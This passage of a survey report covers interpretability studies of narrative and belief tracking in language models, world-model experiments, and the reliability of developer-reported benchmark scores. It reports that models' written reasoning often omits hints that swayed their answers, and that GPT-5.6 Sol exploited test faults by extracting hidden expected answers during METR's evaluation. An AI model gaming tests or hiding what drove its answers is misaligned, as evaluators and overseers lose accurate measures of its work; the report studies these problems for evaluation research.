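*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) takes the second step. The researchers looked for parts of three small open models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) that become more active as a text becomes more like a story. They call this quality narrativity and define it as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the text builds a world.

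The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and kept those whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. This gave 4,435 features across the three models, all but one of which had an automatically written label. One Llama feature, for "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", correlated mainly with the character rating. A Gemma feature for chronological or sequential events correlated with the event rating, and a GPT-2 feature for physical spaces correlated with world building. Many labels were less literary. A Gemma feature for "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, which was higher than the correlation between any of the previous three features and its corresponding rating.

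Removing the features made the models' stories less story-like. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. Without the character features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began giving instructions.

The researchers also measured accuracy on six benchmarks after removing all of a model's narrative features, and again after removing the same number of random ones. The table shows the difference in percentage points, with 95% margins. A negative number means accuracy was lower after removing the narrative features than after removing the random ones.

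| Benchmark | Task | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | Choose the ending of a story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| CosmosQA | Infer unstated causes and effects in personal blogs | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer school science questions (the control) | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer the truth to common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
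| FaithDial | Prefer replies faithful to supplied facts | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Prefer replies that the evidence supports | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

In Russian, Chinese and Hindi versions of the story test, Gemma lost 5.0 to 7.6 points more than with random removal, while Llama showed no clear effect.

The results on the science questions make it unlikely that removing the features simply damaged the models in general. But the researchers chose these features because they are more active on story-like text, so removing them should do more harm on such text whether they represent causes in the story or only its style. The random features matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer or level of activity.

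XStoryCloze had the largest drop, but it is an extension of the Story Cloze Test, where BERT got most of its above-chance accuracy from the endings alone. The questions in CosmosQA are more directly about causes, and the drop there was small. The experiment is good evidence that the features help models process and produce story-like text, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the features represent which events led to which others.

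### Tracing a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) predicted specific wrong answers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what she believes the bottle contains.

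They proposed that the model finds "coffee" as follows:

1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It attaches to each drink the tags of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks for the drink with matching tags and retrieves that drink's own tag, "second".
4. It uses this tag to fetch the word "coffee".

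To test the last two steps in Llama 3 70B, the researchers also ran the model on a story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup holds tea. They copied the activations at the final colon of the prompt, just before the answer, from this run into the run on the original story. If those activations already held the answer word, the model should output "tea". If they held only the tag "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

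Copying the activations at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying them after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to replace the tag with the word between layers 52 and 56. Random damage would not reliably produce "beer", and neither would word association, since neither story gives Carla beer.

Other stories include a sentence stating whether one character can see the other. The researchers copied that sentence's activations from a story in which the character can see the other to a story in which she can't. This changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only up to about layer 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer instead worked only after layer 31. Between these layers, the researchers had to copy both sets of activations, which suggests that the model matches a marker in the sentence with a marker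 in the question and answer.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, but it covers only a narrow ability. No character in these restaurant stories has a false belief. Each one either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, and the prompt includes the rule that characters know only what they do or observe. A general mechanism for tracking who did what to which object could account for most of this ability. That would fit Sahin and colleagues' finding that a model handles false beliefs partly with general mechanisms.

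Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. They also found preliminary signs of it on BigToM, an existing test that does include false beliefs, although there Llama stored the tags in a different part of its activations. They traced only questions that the models answered correctly. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could consistently solve the stories that state who can see whom.

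### Orbits and board games

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the rule behind its data. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then gave it a little extra training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law,

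F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law from the orbits should need only a few examples.

The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and ran the same search on its predictions, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

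The researchers used a similar method for Othello. A model trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then assigned random yes-or-no labels to board positions and gave the model a few labelled games to learn from. A model that keeps track of the board should give the same label to two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained copy. The trained model was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, so it may have learned only what legal play requires about the board.

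The Othello model had still learned something useful. On a new task, identifying which colour had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained copy. Random labels are a harsh test because they are unrelated to the boards.

Two replies from February 2026 dispute the orbit result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise in training. When a model could use only the last two positions, a probe could read the force from it almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it could use 100, a probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about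 0.9).

The model with 100 positions was the more accurate of the two, but it seems to have predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. Better prediction therefore didn't mean a better grasp of causes. The result also shows that a probe can mislead, because force was fairly easy to read from a model that apparently relied on ellipses.

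Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training erased what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that, before the extra training, a probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. Afterwards, the retrained model's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. A probe trained on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the probe alone does not explain the 0.91. They attribute the loss to narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues got their strange formulas after training on 9,000 simulated systems whose stars varied in mass.

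Internò and colleagues give a good reason not to conclude that a model lacked knowledge just because it fails after retraining. However, their own positive evidence shows only that the force can be read out from the original model's internal representations. They didn't alter the force representation to see whether the predicted orbits would change, so the model may have contained the force without using it.

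These results show that a model can predict a sequence almost perfectly without having learned the rule that produced it, and the same caution applies to language models. But none of these models learned from text, so the results don't show whether a language model that has read physics textbooks can apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, labelled only "outcome", and had to predict the remaining force values. Most predictions were poor. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it covered only five solar systems, didn't identify the values as forces, and used models from 2025.

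### Written reasoning

The reasoning that many models write before answering is much easier to inspect than activations. It can reveal where an answer went wrong, as when Claude called an altered story a "classic false belief task". But the written reasoning may leave out what caused the answer.

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers can add a misleading hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. These figures may overstate how often the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence, because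 the study counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without stating that it followed the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) used Claude Sonnet to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. On average, models acknowledged 34.2% of hints that worked through pressure to be consistent, but about 73% of those that involved the grader or unethical information.

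A tidy causal explanation doesn't rule out that the model used a shortcut. A stronger test is to change one step of the model's written reasoning, such as the direction of a cause, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves testers less to examine.

### Small models and chosen features

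Both Prakash and colleagues and Liu, Joshi and colleagues studied activations in language models from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders can't repeat such experiments on the strongest models of December 2026, because the developers keep the internals private. A mechanism in Llama 3 may have no counterpart in those models, or may be one of several they use.

Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's law before they could test for it, and Liu, Joshi and colleagues chose both the three ratings and the cut-off of 0.5. The heads that Studdiford and Lupyan identified as content-sensitive depend on which changes they counted as content. If a search fails, the model may lack the representation or may store it in a form the researchers didn't test for.

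Researchers also haven't agreed on when a representation amounts to understanding. Prakash and colleagues mention one proposal for beliefs, under which a representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across settings, and used by the model. Their tags meet the use criterion well, but the change of location between the restaurant stories and BigToM could count against uniformity. How much uniformity would be enough isn't clear from the names of the four criteria.

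## How developers' reported scores compare with outside measurements

Outsiders can't examine the internals of the strongest models, so they have to judge them mainly by test scores. The first scores to appear usually come from the developer's own tests. Readers need to know whether someone else would get the same score and whether it supports the developer's claim. Luminous, for example, scored 75% on the chain questions by always answering "yes". Someone else would get the same score, but it doesn't show that the model understands causation.

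### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The comparison covers the best model Epoch had tested from each of eight companies, all released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had published no score, so the comparison uses one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. The last column below gives the smallest difference that would have been statistically significant, calculated from the published standard errors.

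| Model | Reported score | Outside score | Difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
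| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But the comparison could reliably detect only large exaggerations. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, if a developer added five points to the true score, the comparison would miss it more than half the time. Much of that error probably comes from the small number of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so comparing the answers one by one would have been more sensitive.

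Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than the outside scores, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be too high about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the average gap is about −0.9 to 3.1 points, counting only the error in the outside scores. Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond may therefore be slightly inflated, but large, general inflation is unlikely.

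### 194 matched pairs

A larger study, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a bigger gap. It used data up to 21 March 2026 to match 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Each pair had one score from the developer and one from an outside tester, for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). Donahue (2026), who wrote the study, reports in *About This Project* that this bias did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

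The direction of the bias in developers' reported scores is more believable than its exact size. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the matching. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks, and judged whether two test setups were the same when the records didn't make this clear. An audit of the project found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards reasoning models when choosing which variant to compare, and arbitrary rules for discarding outliers. SPAR also presents a pair that differs by only 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 5.0.

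### Missing reports and missing settings

Most scores have no second party's result to compare them with. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often not the developer. Results reported only by the developer apparently made up about 15% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a system carries out tasks, and under 1% of results on safety benchmarks.

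Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5%. They found disagreements in 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations with several reporting parties, and in 94 (51.9%) of 181 narrower groups in which more than one organisation had reported on the same metric. The rates may differ so much because most of the 900 combinations had no scores on a shared metric. If so, 51.9% better indicates how often comparable reports disagree, though it comes from a very small part of the collection.

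The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. In a separate article on running benchmarks, Epoch AI reports that an open OpenAI model's scores on GPQA Diamond varied between roughly 74% and 80%, even with the same software and settings. Two honest testers could therefore disagree by more than 5% on a small test.

The public record usually lacks the detail needed to repeat a test exactly. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Part of this difference may come from how the database gathers results. Many outside testers use software that logs settings automatically,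 and a developer may have published a setting in a document that the database doesn't cover.

### How all three findings can be true

Epoch AI checked whether any single gap between developers' scores and outside measurements on a simple multiple-choice test was too large to be chance. SPAR averaged the gaps over many benchmarks, which can reveal a small but consistent tendency. Reuel and colleagues counted disagreements in either direction, so half of their groups could diverge even if developers' scores were no higher on average.

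The benchmarks also differ in how much the test setup matters. It can affect scores much less on GPQA Diamond than on agentic tests, where the model needs software that gives it tools and returns the results. Epoch AI found that switching this software changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another agentic test, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points between two ways of connecting to its model.

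Developers know which settings suit their models, so they can report favourable scores without trying to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. For most of them, the reported score was above the median score from a range of plausible prompts. According to the paper, a developer may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. An outsider who uses one standard prompt for every model will then tend to get lower scores, even if neither side has made an error.

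A developer's comparisons with rival models are less reliable than its score for its own model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. The developers reran the rival models under one setup in only eight of the reports. In 22, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other reports, where conditions may have differed. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

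### Astra's changing launch figures

OpenAI revised several scores within hours of announcing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. On the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test, the reported score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%.

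The changes in the mathematics scores look large partly because that level has only 41 private problems. The published percentages match whole numbers out of 41, so Fable 5.1 apparently went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, while Astra stayed at 40.

Some revisions were unfavourable to Astra. OpenAI raised its older model's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. A benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI agreed that late changes are normal but wanted companies to explain them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy,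 who worked on Evaluation Cards, said OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted Llama 4's launch scores by testing an internal version of the model. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. One of the eight models in the GPQA comparison is a Llama 4 model, and its score there was not statistically unusual.

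### Correct scores and broader claims

A developer's reported score can be correct even when the claim based on it is too broad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reproduced DeepSeek's reported score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own set of nine benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

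CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or training on similar public material may have helped more on the public tests. The comparison isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

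A similar gap appeared with another Chinese model two months later. Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but these were on science and mathematics tests, which have little bearing on a claim about coding. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, significantly below the older Opus 4.6. A developer that reports a high CLadder score as proof of causal understanding would likewise be inferring a general ability from one test.

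The GLM-5.2 report also shows why an outsider might fail to reproduce a score that a developer reported honestly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

### Faults in the tests

Two testers can also agree on a score because they used the same faulty test. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. OpenAI released this 500-problem version in 2024 after experts checked the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

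OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected working solutions that used a different name. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the original problems or their human-written fixes from memory. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

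Outside testing doesn't remove this problem. About 82 of the test's 500 problems (16%) are flawed, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet the testing company Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5* that the model scored 95.00%. If the run covered all 500 problems, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from coding conventions or remembered the fixes, and the score would be the same in both cases.

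OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after OpenAI audited the test and judged about 30% of its public tasks to be broken. Models had already reached 80.3% on the public tasks. The audit's two methods left 66% or 73% of them intact, so some passes must have been on tasks judged broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, which makes it hard for others to recalculate the scores.

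Outside testers' benchmarks have faults too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. By 12 June, it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Earlier scores, whether from developers or outsiders, came from a version with these errors. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason for care when comparing its scores with its rivals'.

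### Successes that may not count

An outside measurement can depend heavily on what the tester counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

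| Treatment of exploited faults | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives credit for reading the answer. A story test could have the same problem if an agent with internet access looked up the ending of a novel.

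Testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had difficulty knowing which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safety filters screened each prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the interface most testers use, Fable 5 refused them unless the tester had switched on the same fallback to Opus 4.8.

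Vals AI published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. Its overall score on the company's index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The scores with help reflect what a customer with the fallback receives, and the lower scores reflect what Fable 5 delivers alone with its filters on, so neither set isolates what the underlying model can do.

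Anthropic estimated that the fallback would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, and Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, repeated that estimate alongside its own results. The Decoder reports that about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's broad index of tests went to the older model. Both figures can be right, because questions about advanced biology are more common in these tests than in ordinary use. A causal benchmark with many questions about drugs and diseases might well set off the same filters.

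The problem continued with the next version. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave the model a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks. The score fell to 79.03% when tasks that needed a fallback model counted as failures.

### Limits of outside testers

When an outside score is lower than the developer's, the outside score may be the inaccurate one. Outside testers often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and the hosting can be faulty. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found cut-off answers, empty replies and, in one case, a reasoning setting that never reached the model. These problems were worse with newer models than with established ones, and testers want to publish soon after a release. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of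 its prompts, software and limits on output.

Developers can also correct their own accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended its documentation for Fable 5 because it had described a grading change that wasn't yet part of the runs behind the published scores. An outsider who followed the original description would have used different grading from those runs.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its report. The review didn't change METR's conclusions, but METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that rested on private information. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts, including the private questions, for 30 days.

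Private tests protect against contamination, but their results are harder to check. CAISI hadn't published a full description of PortBench when it used the test to dispute DeepSeek's standing, and as a government body it may have a national interest in the comparison. Developers' internal tests have the same weakness, and developers usually explain them less. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, although OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was vetted.

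### Causal and narrative tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from science, mathematics and coding. No published study appears to compare developers' scores on causal or narrative tests with outside measurements of the same models.

The closest case is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which Meta advertised in 2025 as able to take in 10 million tokens at once. The Decoder reported that on an outside test, Fiction.liveBench, Scout scored 15.6% on questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. According to Epoch AI, the test has only 36 questions about 30 stories, and they require a reader to follow the order of events, work out what characters think and infer what the text leaves unstated. OpenAI's o3 later scored 100% at a similar length, The Decoder reported, so long stories were not beyond every model of the time. Scout's result doesn't contradict Meta's claim, which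 was about how much text the model could accept, not how well it would understand a story.

Disagreements may be larger on causal and narrative tests than on GPQA Diamond because many of these tests need a model grader. Changing the grader can change the scores greatly, as it apparently did with the contradictions in long stories. Even on CounterBench, which uses yes-or-no questions, two outside teams got very different scores for OpenAI's models.

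## How a reviewer should weigh a reported success rate

Most causal and narrative tests have no independent score to compare with the developer's, so a reviewer usually has to start from the developer's figure. Suppose a developer announces that its system "understands" stories because it answered 92% of 400 questions correctly. The developer wrote the questions, ten on each of 40 short stories, with four answer choices per question. How much more confident should this make a reviewer that the system follows the stories and doesn't just match patterns?

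### The margin of error

The system got 368 of 400 questions right, or 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.0136, so the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 95%. That range accounts for the slightly different score the system would have got on another 400 questions of the same kind.

Even for that purpose, the interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 400 questions as unrelated. A system that misreads who lit the stove will miss several questions about that story. If answers to the 10 questions on each story have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 questions then carry about as much information as 143 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to about 88% to 96%.

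Statisticians working with the US standards agency NIST distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate uncertainty and the difficulty of each question. The developer's claim is about stories in general, so the wider accuracy is more relevant, and estimating it from a particular set of 40 stories adds uncertainty.

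Neither interval accounts for a wrong answer key, questions that give away their answers, stories that leaked into the training data, or a prompt that the developer picked because it scored well. More questions of the same kind wouldn't fix any of these problems. With 40,000 unrelated questions, the margin would shrink to about a quarter of a point, but the result would be no better evidence that the system understands.

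### From the score to the claim

What matters for the claim is how much likelier the score is if the system understands stories than if it matches patterns. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a system that understands would score this well with probability 0.9, and a pattern matcher with probability 0.6. The rule for updating is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | understands) / P(result | matches patterns).

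Suppose the reviewer also gives the system a held-out test of altered pairs. A system that understands would pass with probability 0.8, and a pattern matcher would pass with probability 0.1.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds of understanding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 50% |
| 92% on the developer's questions | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| … then a pass on the altered pairs | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 12 | 92% |
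| … or a failure on them | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 0.33 | 25% |

The 92% in the last column matches the reported score only by coincidence. The developer's 400 questions change the reviewer's estimate by ten points, while one well-made test changes it much more in either direction. Her starting estimate also matters. If it had been 20%, the same score and the same pass would have raised it to 75%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the two results are independent once we know which kind of system we are testing. Weaknesses shared by the two tests break this assumption. If the reviewer makes her pairs by editing the developer's own questions, a pattern matcher that found a shortcut in the first test may find it again in the second. Suppose it would then pass with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1. The factor drops from 8 to 1.33, and a pass raises her confidence to only 67%. Using the same model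 grader, the same question generator or stories from the same website could weaken the evidence in a similar way.

The calculation also allows for only two kinds of system. Real systems mix mechanisms, so the answer applies to questions like these and not to the system as a whole. Most of the review is finding better values for the 0.9 and the 0.6.

### The claim and the questions

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI tests, first separates claims about a criterion, which can be measured more or less directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract quality that has to be inferred. "Answers 92% of questions like these" is a claim about a criterion, while "understands stories" is a claim about a construct and needs more support. The reviewer should have the developer write down a claim between these two that could turn out to be false, such as that the system can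 explain why characters act as they do in unfamiliar stories of up to 2,000 words.

Next she should find out who wrote, chose and marked the questions. Reviewers can easily overlook how the questions were chosen. A developer may in good faith remove a question as unclear after its system gets it wrong, without looking as hard at the questions the system got right. If the developer started with 440 questions and dropped 40 that the system had missed, a score of 368 / 400, or 92%, would have been 368 / 440, or 84%, on the full set. Marking is simple here because each question has four fixed options. If a model had marked free-form answers, the reviewer would also need to test whether it marked fluent wrong answers as correct.

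### Baselines

She can then ask for the score without the stories, or measure it herself. If the system still gets 70%, and guessing gives 25%, it keeps (70 − 25) / (92 − 25), or about two thirds, of its margin over guessing. A pattern matcher would then quite likely have reached 92% on the full test. If the reviewer raises her estimate of that probability from 0.6 to 0.85, the developer's result raises her confidence that the system understands the stories from 50% to only 51%. If the score without the stories is 30%, she might lower the estimate to 0.2, and the same 92% raises her confidence to 82%. She shouldn't lower the estimate much further, because a pattern matcher may use a shortcut that needs both the story and the question.

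A human baseline also helps a reviewer interpret the score. If attentive readers score 93%, the system does about as well as they do, and some of its remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions. If they score only 75%, the system agrees with the answer key more often than they do. It may be a better reader, but it may also have learned quirks in the key.

### Tuning, unreported runs and the setup

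Developers may have chosen their prompt by trying several on the same 400 questions used for the reported score. Suppose they tried twenty equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%. If the scores varied independently, the best of the twenty would average nearly 93%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same hard questions cause errors with every prompt. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of stories and reporting the score on another.

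Unreported runs can do more harm than tuning. Suppose the developer ran three separate story tests and would have announced any good result. With the earlier probabilities, a pattern matcher has a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of doing well on at least one, and a system that understands almost always will. One good result then raises the reviewer's confidence that the system understands from 50% to only 52%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research that found selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. An outsider can't see the missing runs, so the reviewer should ask for a written statement of every story test the developer ran on this system and its earlier versions.

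A success rate can depend as much on the test setup as on the model. The reviewer needs the exact model version, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but most public results leave out at least one basic setting. The number of attempts alone could explain a high score. A system that gets each question right 57% of the time will score about 92% if it has three independent attempts at each question and the developer counts any success (1 − 0.43³ ≈ 0.92). A web search tool might also have let the system find a plot summary.

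### Results by item

An average can hide the part that matters. Suppose the developer hands over the result for each question, and the reviewer sorts them.

| What the question asks about | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail stated in one sentence | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| The order of events | 100 | 93 | 93% |
| Why something happened or why someone acted | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 400 | 368 | 92% |

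The questions closest to the claim make up an eighth of the test, and the system got 60% of them right. Because there are so few, the confidence interval for that rate runs from about 46% to 74%. The developer could truthfully say that its system finds details in short stories very well, which is a useful ability but not the one claimed.

Repeated runs show whether a system's errors are consistent, which a single run can't. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), based on tests of 14 models with five runs of each task, distinguishes a system that fails the same tasks every time from one that fails different tasks on each run, even when both have the same accuracy. If the same 32 questions go wrong each time, the reviewer can study them and warn users about that kind of question. If the errors change from run to run, no answer is safe to rely on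 without a check. The Princeton researchers also found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally.

### The reviewer's own pairs

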